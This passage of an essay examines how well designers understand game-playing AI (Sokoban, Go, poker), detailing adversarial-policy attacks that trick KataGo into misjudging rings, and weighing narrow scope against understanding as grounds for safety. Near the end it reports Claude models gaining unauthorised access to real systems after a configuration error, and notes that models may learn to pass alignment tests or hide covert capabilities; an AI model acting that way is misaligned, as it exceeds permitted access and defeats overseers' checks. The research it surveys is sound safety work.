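Even so, the network behaves as if it plans. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), it performs better with extra thinking time and tends to pace around before committing to a course of action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained small probes, with 160 weights each, to predict from the activations for one square whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction.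 Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with another. When the researchers changed the activations that encoded a plan, the network's behaviour changed too.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and explained much of how the network makes these plans. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid laid over the level. They inspected every one by hand:

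| What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|
| The future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| The future path of the player, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The next step | 8 |
| The positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| Nothing they could identify | 21 |

A high number on a square in a "box moves right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan in roughly four stages, which overlap:

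1. Some filters start short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other filters extend each piece by a square at a time, preferring to go straight on and turning when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters spread these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route take over.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

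The tests of this account are better than those for any of the chess or Go networks. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of the 59 path channels at every step, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for the next step made the player do something else more than 98% of the time. Editing the channels for a box's path worked in 86% of cases, slightly better than the earlier probes.

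The researchers also used the explanation to change how the network behaved. It had trained on 10 by 10 grids, and long paths tend to fade. When they multiplied the filters that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level. They could also make it take the longer of two routes. The network seems to favour short routes only because they join up first, not because it compares lengths, even though training penalised every step.

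Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only "partially" reverse-engineered the network, and they have not labelled about a fifth of its memory channels. They analysed one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others. A demanding next step would be to write a Sokoban player by hand from their description and see how many levels it solves. That is close to the standard Lillicrap and Kording set for understanding a trained network, and it seems feasible for Sokoban but not for Go.

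### How much of the play is explained?

Researchers have probably explained most of how the Sokoban network plans. They have explained only a small part of how the chess and Go networks work, and nobody can put a sensible percentage on it. The look-ahead experiments started by discarding about 97% of the available puzzles, mostly because the weaker network could solve them. Du's ladder result is precise but covers only one shape in one direction. Du wrote that a general understanding of the network's mechanism was "almost certainly intractable with current techniques". Techniques have improved since 2023, for example through sparse features, but the 2026 chess study still explains moves one at a time.

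Findings from chess carry over to Go only partly. Probing works about equally well in both games, and the logit lens gives recognisable moves in both, although Leela Zero's intermediate choices don't come close to its final one until after layer 30 of 40. It is less clear whether the look-ahead finding carries over. Jenner and colleagues could find look-ahead in chess because their network stores information at the squares involved in a move and can pass it between any two squares in a single layer. Leela Zero can pass information only between neighbouring points in each layer, so it can't use the same mechanism, though it might use a slower version. Go has many problems with one correct sequence of moves, such as those about saving or killing a group, so researchers could repeat the chess experiments on them.

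Networks may also learn different kinds of things from Go than from Sokoban. Du chose Go partly because it has only one kind of piece and the same shapes recur all over the board, which should encourage a network to learn general rules. An expert player who had trained Go networks replied that they seem to learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead. The player cited positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect whether a large group is one move from capture, which a general method of counting liberties would get right. If most of what a Go network has learned is like this, there may be no account of it as tidy as the one for Sokoban.

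None of this research was available when the programs played their famous matches. The study of AlphaZero's chess concepts came out in November 2021, more than five years after AlphaGo beat Lee. Hassabis is an author of both DeepMind studies, so some of AlphaGo's makers now know something about what a later network learned, but that network plays chess. People outside DeepMind did the studies of ladders and stone patterns, which come closest to the question of how a program like AlphaGo judges a position, and they used networks that DeepMind didn't train.

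## Did the designers know where their programs would fail?

Designers might know where a program goes wrong without being able to explain how it works. For example, someone who had watched AlphaGo play thousands of games could know which positions it misjudges but have no idea what the value network computes. Lee Sedol's move 78 suggests that DeepMind lacked this knowledge in March 2016, but it exposed only one mistake in one match. Since then, several groups have looked for failures more systematically, often by training a second program solely to beat the first.

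In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind trained a new copy of AlphaZero and then trained an opponent to exploit it. The team included Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, who had helped build AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

In Go, the opponent learned to win no matter how many simulations AlphaZero ran. It kept placing stones until the board was nearly full, and then passed. AlphaZero passed too, which ended the game, and lost on the count, although its value network had been predicting a certain win. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game, but the computer scoring rules leave them on the board. In one case the search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then it had visited passing so many times that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

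Timbers and colleagues offer only a "best guess" about the cause, which is that the network saw such boards at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they were losing positions. They trained this network themselves, but they learned about the weakness by watching another program exploit it.

The same method found no way to beat the researchers' chess program once the program had trained for long enough, even though the program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish. The researchers think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a program is sound.

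### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Most later attacks have been on KataGo, which its main developer, David Wu, released in 2019. KataGo follows AlphaZero's method, but Wu put back some of the Go knowledge that DeepMind had removed. For example, one input marks stones that a ladder can capture. The network can also combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Wu wrote the code, plays Go well and has maintained the program for years, so if any designer could have predicted a program's failures, it should have been him.

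Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. Their training method was close to AlphaZero's, with these changes:

- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's policy network.
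- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, a trick like the one that worked against AlphaZero. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

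They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary gets KataGo to surround one of the adversary's groups with a long chain of stones that forms a ring. KataGo misjudges the fight between the ring and the stones inside it, and the adversary eventually captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

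The adversary always ran 600 simulations per move. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, it got these results:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, as it did with the forgotten chess puzzles, but not nearly enough.

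The adversary is a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, but a person can exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned how by studying the adversary's games. On the KGS server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

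Other Go programs also have this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, and its search still modeled both opponents as KataGo. People using the trick themselves have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals used it for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. No program can play Go perfectly, so Wu could be sure that KataGo had weaknesses, but he evidently didn't know about this one.

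### What the developer could explain afterwards

After seeing the attack, Wu had a good idea of what might be wrong. He described it in early 2023 in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Go has been un-solved*.

As in Leela Zero, most information in KataGo's network travelled only between neighbouring points in each layer. Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals along the chain of stones, with each stone adding its own. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the totals can go round and the network counts the same liberties again. In an invented example, the network could count a ring's four liberties as eight after one lap and twelve after two. It would then rate the ring as safe when it was about to be captured.

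Wu had some evidence for this explanation. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement usually disappeared. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, made the same mistake in his test positions. He also estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a faulty counting method would almost always give the right answer in training. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was roughly right.

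That is a much better explanation than anyone at DeepMind gave for move 37 or move 78, because it predicts which positions KataGo should fail on and which similar ones it shouldn't. But nobody has found the counting method in the weights. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of boards that differed by one stone, which completed or broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, and then a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show roughly where to look for the method, but not what those channels compute.

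In the later Go Magic interview, Wu emphasised a different shortcut. Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false and won't keep the group alive. In some ring-shaped groups, two eyes that look false by this rule are real. Wu said people were still not entirely sure why networks make the mistake. Both of his explanations involve a rule of thumb that fails on rings. Both could be partly right, but he can't tell from the network which rule it uses.

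### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with rings already on the board. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo, trained on more of Wu's hand-made positions. They also ran their own contest between an attacker and a defender, which took turns improving over nine rounds. Finally, they built a new Go program with a transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board.

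| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
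| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new, and Wu's theory about rings could not have predicted it. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently ready to capture one in return, but that capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under that rule and has an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

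In the nine-round contest, the defender learned to beat each attacker within its round, usually in more than 95% of games. It then lost to the next attacker, which used a slightly different ring. Human players find the differences minor and the right defence about equally easy in every case. The network seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

Wu had thought the network's neighbour-to-neighbour design was probably one cause, although he also wrote that he had "no idea" whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to rings, and it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. The neighbour-to-neighbour design therefore can't be the whole cause, but the rarity of rings in training still could be. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, because a program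 that only plays its equal may never explore such positions.

The defences did help somewhat. The new ring attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. The long, thin ring won only 4% against the nine-round defender at 4,096 simulations. With far more training of this kind, finding attacks might take too much computing to be practical. But the attacker used 18 times as much computing as the defender in the contest, so finding enough different attacks to train against would also take a lot of computing.

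Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the known ring positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of ring size, eyes and liberties to cover with examples. KataGo later adopted transformers, around the end of July 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new design makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Those fights may well include some rings, but Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the weakness.

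### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. The match was quite different from Pelrine's games, which had exposed a flaw.

Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Beforehand he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. Both winning margins were smaller than his head start, so KataGo made up part of that lead even in the games it lost.

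He also won with ordinary good play. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He later cut a large group in two and won the fight. In the third game he mostly secured territory and avoided fighting.

The result suggests that some people had overestimated KataGo's strength against Shin. The Korea Times (2026) reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and that some analysts thought a player might need six stones. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. A three-game match can't settle the right handicap, but six now looks like too many for him.

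Shin was the best player in the world and had studied KataGo for months, but he still needed a two-stone handicap against it. Pelrine, who knew about the ring, could beat an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A match between strong players measures how well a program usually plays, and can easily miss a weakness like the one Pelrine used.

### Poker programs that did worse than folding

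Poker researchers ran into the same problem with tournaments. From 2011, they could compute how exploitable a limit hold'em strategy was, and Bowling's group later used this to measure Cepheus's worst case. No-limit hold'em is far too large for this, so researchers ranked no-limit programs by playing them against each other.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, the attacking program that later lost to DeepStack. After each action, the attacking program uses its opponent's known strategy to update the probability of each hand the opponent could hold. It then picks the most profitable action, crudely assuming that nobody will bet again.

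Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and local best response has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 chips. If it bets 10 and the opponent folds 60% of the time, it wins the pot in those cases. When the opponent calls, they tend to have a better hand, so its chance of winning falls to, say, 20%. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips

so it bets. A program that folds too often in some situation will lose chips to this simple calculation again and again.

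The table shows how much local best response won from four competition programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 750.

| Program | Using only folds and calls | Adding pot-sized and all-in bets | Using 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
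| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

(In the last two columns, local best response only checked or called until the third betting round, because it tends to bet too much too early.)

Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where the top three programs' matches against each other were decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Both could be exploited for more than a hundred times that margin. Act1 was the hardest to exploit, although Slumbot had beaten it head to head.

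Two of the programs came from Bowling's own group at Alberta. The designers knew their simplifications left gaps, and Zinkevich and colleagues had warned about this in 2007. But until this test, the designers had no measurement of how large the gaps were in no-limit play.

They could, however, identify the cause. Most of the losses appeared even when local best response used only pot-sized and all-in bets. The programs had almost certainly included those sizes in their simplified games, so unfamiliar bets couldn't be the main problem. That left the grouping of similar hands. Lisý and Bowling then tested a program that distinguished every hand but, to make that possible, had solved the game with very few bet sizes. It lost 2,403 thousandths of a big blind per hand once its opponent used other sizes. They concluded that no-limit poker needed a different approach. Bowling's group presented one,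 DeepStack, a few weeks later.

DeepStack beat local best response, but that doesn't put an upper limit on its exploitability. Local best response lost 536 thousandths per hand to the program that distinguished every hand when it could use only the bet sizes that program had solved. A perfect opponent with the same choices would have won 90. So local best response can lose heavily to a strategy that a better attacker would beat. Cepheus's designers have a computed worst case for limit hold'em, but designers of no-limit programs have only the results of attacks that people have tried.

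### Doesn't every program have bugs?

Hand-written software also fails in ways its makers didn't expect, so a failure alone doesn't show that designers don't understand their program. A better test is whether they can find and fix the cause once someone shows them the failure.

KataGo's passing mistake meets this test fairly well, since a short rule stopped it completely. But the rule works from outside the network, so writing it didn't require knowing why the network passed. The poker designers also did well, because they traced the losses to simplifications they had chosen and changed the design.

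Wu has had less success with the ring, although he has known about it for several years and has a plausible theory of the cause. He told Go Magic that he writes code almost as if it were a proof, keeping track of the conditions that have to hold at each step. If the problem were a hand-written liberty counter going round in circles, he could make it mark the stones it had already counted, and it would work for rings of every size. But he doesn't know which numbers in the network do the counting, so he can only add examples.

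Strong human players have weaknesses too, but it would take another very strong player to exploit them, as one commenter on *Go has been un-solved* argued about the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Beginners can usually avoid the ring once someone explains it to them.

Designers can also lose a fix made through examples when they train a new network. KataGo once had trouble with a complicated opening called the flying dagger, and Wu fixed it with hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues didn't include those positions when they trained their transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness seemed to return when the professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against the transformer.

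## Are these programs low risk because they are understood or because they are narrow?

When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, the worst that can happen is that it loses a game of Go. Its developer did not foresee this weakness and does not fully understand it, but the weakness has never hurt anyone. People who call game-playing programs safe seem to be right, whatever their reasons.

Two different arguments lead to this verdict. The argument from understanding goes like this:

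1. The designers understand how the program decides.
2. Designers who understand how a program decides can foresee harmful decisions and prevent them.
3. So the program is unlikely to do serious harm.

The argument from scope leaves out the designers' understanding altogether:

1. The program can only choose moves in one game.
2. No series of moves in that game, good or bad, can do serious harm.
3. So the program is unlikely to do serious harm.

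The claim that the designers understand how the program decides is false for AlphaGo if it means that they could say what the value network responds to. It is a little more defensible for Cepheus, whose designers can at least put a limit on its losses. Whether understanding prevents harm is also doubtful, because a designer can foresee the harm and release the program anyway, or build it to do harm.

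The argument that AlphaGo was low risk because it was narrow seems sound for the way DeepMind used it. But the argument holds only if no series of moves can do serious harm. That depends partly on the world outside the program, so it could stop being true even if the code stayed the same.

### Changing one thing at a time

AlphaGo could still be safe partly because it is understood and partly because it is narrow. One way to test this is to change one factor while holding the other fixed.

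Deep Blue and AlphaGo could only choose moves in a board game. Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it scored a position, but AlphaGo's engineers could not do the same for their program. AlphaGo was still no more dangerous than Deep Blue, so understanding was not what made these programs harmless. Even if DeepMind had encrypted AlphaGo's weights so that the program ran but nobody could ever inspect it, the worst it could have done was lose a game.

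A program can be easy to understand and still be dangerous. A teenager could fully understand three lines of code that launch a missile whenever two out of three sensors report an attack, but the program would be extremely dangerous because sensors can be wrong. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, recalls that a moonrise and a flock of geese have both set off missile early-warning systems. Each time, a person was there to stop any retaliation. Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, was one of many who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan of 1983 to shoot down missiles with lasers. The system would have had to act within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene, and he thought a false alarm would probably start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent.

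Someone who understands the three lines knows what the program will do for every combination of sensor readings, but not which readings it will receive. In Go this hardly matters, because the program receives the exact position and the rules determine what happens next.

If a network as opaque as AlphaGo's ran a company's office, with access to its email, bank accounts and software, it might take a million actions a day. Even if it got 99.999% of them right, it would take ten wrong actions a day. Most would be trivial, like sending an email to the wrong colleague, but one could empty an account. This system would be far riskier than AlphaGo, even though it would be very reliable by most standards and AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol.

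These cases suggest that understanding and scope affect different parts of a risk. *Risk levels*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that European law defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Understanding can make harm less likely, because designers who know where a program goes wrong can fix it or avoid those situations. Narrow scope limits how severe the harm can be. It hardly matters how often a program makes mistakes if the worst possible result is a lost game, but if a mistake could empty a bank account, both the error rate and the designers' understanding matter a great deal.

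### What narrow scope limits

Saying that AlphaGo "only plays Go" combines several limits. One is on its input. AlphaGo Zero receives no information about who its opponent is, what the match is worth or whether someone might switch it off.

The program's actions are also limited. Hand-written code turns the network's numerical output into a move, a pass or a resignation. The search tries only legal moves, so it cannot evaluate plans to win by distracting the opponent or cutting the power.

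The program's knowledge of the world is just as limited. It learned from games, and the only thing it can simulate is another game.

AlphaGo's goal of winning is harmless only because placing stones is the one way AlphaGo can pursue it. A program with the same goal that could also send messages or move money might find harmful ways to win, even though the goal is clear and ends with the game.

People can check most of these limits without understanding the networks, because ordinary code outside the networks enforces them. A programmer can read that code and confirm that the output goes only to the board. So the argument from scope requires understanding only how the program connects to everything around it. AlphaGo's designers understood those connections, and to that extent the claim that they understood their program well enough to call it safe is probably right.

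The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) similarly writes in *Keep the Future Human* that narrow AI has predictable scope and behaviour but can have unpredictable results. A top chess program may play moves that nobody could foresee, but it generally won't do anything except play chess. He argues that all three can be unpredictable in general-purpose AI, including what the system turns out to be able to do.

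However, a program can be as narrow as AlphaGo in all these ways and still do damage. Bundy mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, in which very fast automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. A simple trading program can only buy or sell, is designed to make a profit, and has no information about the world except prices. The important difference from AlphaGo is that the trading program's moves are real trades. The table compares AlphaGo Zero with typical systems of other kinds.

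| System | What it receives | What it can do | Result of a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Stones, recent positions, whose turn it is | Place a stone, pass or resign | A lost game |
| Simple trading program | Prices | Buy or sell | Losses for its owner, and sometimes for the whole market |
| Software that sorts job applications | A CV | Give a score | A good candidate misses out on a job |
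| General-purpose agent | Text, images, files and web pages | Whatever its tools allow | Depends on the tools |

The first three have almost equally narrow inputs and actions. AlphaGo Zero is safer than the other two because nobody's money or job depends on its moves.

### How people justify the verdict

Bundy is the clearest example of someone who thinks AlphaGo is harmless because it is narrow. He lists it with Deep Blue, a self-driving car and IBM's quiz program Watson as systems with great expertise in a very narrow area and none elsewhere. He points out that AlphaGo even needed a person to move its pieces. He also writes that AI systems are "inherently hard to verify" and wants them to be able to explain their reasoning to users. He doesn't claim that anyone understands how AlphaGo decides.

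In his view, the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and they threaten individuals more than humanity. People see a program beat everyone at Go, assume it must be clever in other ways, and trust it with things it can't do. This is a good reason to be careful with a narrow system, but the danger arises when people use the system outside its scope.

Bundy also expected AI to remain a "zoo" of specialised machines for the foreseeable future. This turned out to be wrong, since general-purpose systems now write code, analyse images and answer questions in most fields. His reason for not fearing AlphaGo still holds, but it doesn't apply to these systems.

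Aguirre is far more worried about AI than Bundy and wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, but he treats Go programs in much the same way. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a Go program has very little generality. He proposes holding developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning responsible for any harm even if they were not at fault. Developers could avoid this by making the case that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they have sufficient guarantees of its safety.

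Aguirre regards neural networks in general as largely unexplainable, so understanding can't be what separates safe from dangerous systems in his scheme. He doesn't treat narrowness as proof of safety, either. Self-driving cars would stay under existing regulation, and he adds in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and only answers questions. Its answers could help someone make a virus. Go is a harmless subject as well as a narrow one, so narrowness is only part of the reason Go programs are low risk.

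European law follows the same pattern. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets four levels of risk. The European Commission puts AI-enabled video games and spam filters at the lowest level, for which the Act introduces no rules. The Commission doesn't mention Go or poker programs, but they presumably belong at that level too.

According to the National Law Review, minimal risk is the category for everything that doesn't fall into another one. A game can therefore qualify without passing any test of transparency. The Council of the EU describes the law as dealing with the risks of specific uses of AI, so a game's features can create legal duties. If a game uses AI to recognise players' emotions, for example, whoever runs the system has to tell the players.

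The Commission does give opacity as a reason for the law. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated an applicant for a job or a public benefit unfairly. But this concern leads to rules only for certain uses. Software that sorts CVs or scores people's credit counts as high risk, even if its network is smaller and simpler than AlphaGo's.

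The duties for high-risk systems, which begin to apply in December 2027, include keeping logs, documenting the system, arranging human oversight and making sure the system is accurate and robust. These duties cover knowledge of the procedure, of individual runs and, to some extent, of behaviour. As the Commission summarises them, they do not require anyone to explain what a network has learned.

General-purpose models have separate rules, with additional duties for those that may pose "systemic risks" because they are very capable or widely used. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor in placing it in this group. Here too, regulators look mainly at what a system can do.

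### Limited ability is weaker than limited scope

Evaluators of general-purpose models have reached a similar conclusion for similar reasons. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims that nobody intended, posed little risk of catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the company's internal report, so it is more an informed opinion than a measurement.

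Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also begins with capabilities. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Claims about the models' alignment and about monitoring follow.

This resembles the argument from scope, since in both cases the system is low risk because of what it can't do. But AlphaGo's code restricts it to playing Go. With ten times as much training, it would play better but still couldn't send an email. A general-purpose model may already have access to email, a web browser and a company's software, and is then limited by how well it can use them. Evaluators have to estimate that ability from tests, and the next model may be much better.

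Anthropic acknowledges the problem by listing, among the limitations of its argument, the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models get larger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a kind of safeguard that AlphaGo does not need.

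As systems become more capable, understanding can't yet replace narrowness as the reason they are low risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody had to ask whether AlphaGo really wanted to win at Go or only appeared to, because it would have been harmless either way.

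### What understanding would add

The argument that a program is low risk because it is narrow doesn't help people who want a system to do more. Bundy's example is a medical program that recommends the wrong treatment because the patient has a disease it can't diagnose. Its owners could keep it safe by restricting it to the diseases it handles well, but they would need to know which those are. A good record on past patients helps only if future patients resemble them. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record until an opponent found that it could be beaten with ring-shaped groups of stones.

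Knowing the mechanism could work better, because it might show in advance which new cases will cause trouble. In a small example from the Sokoban research, Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation of how the network extends paths to make it solve a much larger level than those it had trained on. Nobody could do this for the office network in the earlier example, though it would be very useful.

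A guarantee can also matter in a system that stays narrow. Suppose Cepheus plays for real money with a big blind of $100. Its measured exploitability means that even a perfect opponent would win only about ten cents a hand on average, or $1,000 over 10,000 hands. Slumbot, which plays the no-limit game, lost about four big blinds a hand to local best response. At the same stakes, that is $400 a hand, or $4 million over 10,000 hands. Both programs can only fold, call and bet, but an owner with $50,000 in savings could cover the average loss only with Cepheus, which has the guarantee.

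Aguirre's proposal treats a guarantee as a separate route to lower liability. He wants developers to provide quantitative guarantees of safety and control before building the most capable systems. Such guarantees, if anyone could provide them, would be a better basis for trusting a powerful system than a limit on its abilities. But the guarantee for Cepheus depends on exact rules and on one player's loss being the other's gain, and few situations outside games are like that.

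Explanations can also be valuable for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A rejected job applicant may want to know whether the software marked them down for something irrelevant. Knowing that the software can only score CVs wouldn't answer that question.

### When the methods leave the game

The argument from scope applies to a trained program, not to the method that produced it. DeepMind soon extended AlphaZero's method in MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. Aguirre lists MuZero as a general-purpose system alongside GPT-4. That seems generous because, although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate, narrow network for each game.

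That is less true of the systems that followed. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. He says the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, also use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He expects AlphaGo's search and planning, combined with specialised tools and Gemini's knowledge of the world, to be critical for artificial general intelligence.

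Someone who understands how AlphaZero learned therefore understands part of how companies now train much broader systems. But none of the reasons for thinking AlphaZero harmless apply to these systems. A system like Gemini takes in text, images and video, and people can give it tools that act on the world. Its training goals are also less exact. The score in Go is exactly what the designers want, whereas a general-purpose model learns partly from people's ratings of its answers, and people can rate a wrong answer highly.

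The poker researchers had other uses in mind from the start. Sandholm and Brown wrote that the techniques in Libratus "are not specific to poker", and Carnegie Mellon University reports that they named business negotiation, cybersecurity, finance, strategic pricing and military applications. This qualifies the reassurance Bershidsky offered in his 2017 newspaper column, *A poker-winning machine is no threat*. He was writing about jobs, but his argument relies on the program's narrow scope, because poker has well-defined rules and a business negotiation has few or none. He also thought that winning at poker with several players would take far more computing power and probably more ingenious shortcuts, but Pluribus won at that form of the game two years later.

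In early 2018 Sandholm founded Strategy Robot to adapt his laboratory's technology for government use, including war games and simulations. That August it received a two-year contract of up to $10 million from the US Army, according to a press report republished by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. When Pluribus appeared, its makers told Quartz that they would not use its poker-specific code for defence. That commitment did not cover the general methods, which Strategy Robot was already selling. An official says in the US Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* that the research behind Pluribus is extremely relevant to cybersecurity and defence.

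Sandholm has said that his approach can handle simulations that involve deciding where to place military units, and iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military* suggests that officers may receive some surprising recommendations. Suppose a program of this kind recommends sending a unit north with 37% probability and south otherwise. As in poker, the 37% may serve to keep the opponent guessing across many possible situations and have little to do with this one. An officer could find it very hard to judge whether the number is sensible.

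Any guarantee would also apply, at best, only to the simulated conflict, just as the early poker programs had guarantees only for their simplified games. Poker researchers at least knew the rules of the full game, but someone modeling a real conflict has to guess what the enemy can do and what it wants. The proof would not show whether those guesses are right.

The program might be as narrow as Libratus, taking a list of positions as input and giving a list of moves as output. Only what people do with the moves has changed. This kind of change can even happen by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to be in a closed simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

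Requiring a person to approve each recommendation is a weak safeguard if that person can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Bundy notes that AlphaGo needed someone to move its pieces. Aja Huang did this, and he placed every stone AlphaGo chose, including the ones that lost the fourth game. By the team's own account, none of its members knew Go well enough to overrule the program. An officer who couldn't judge a program's recommendations would be in the same position when directing soldiers.
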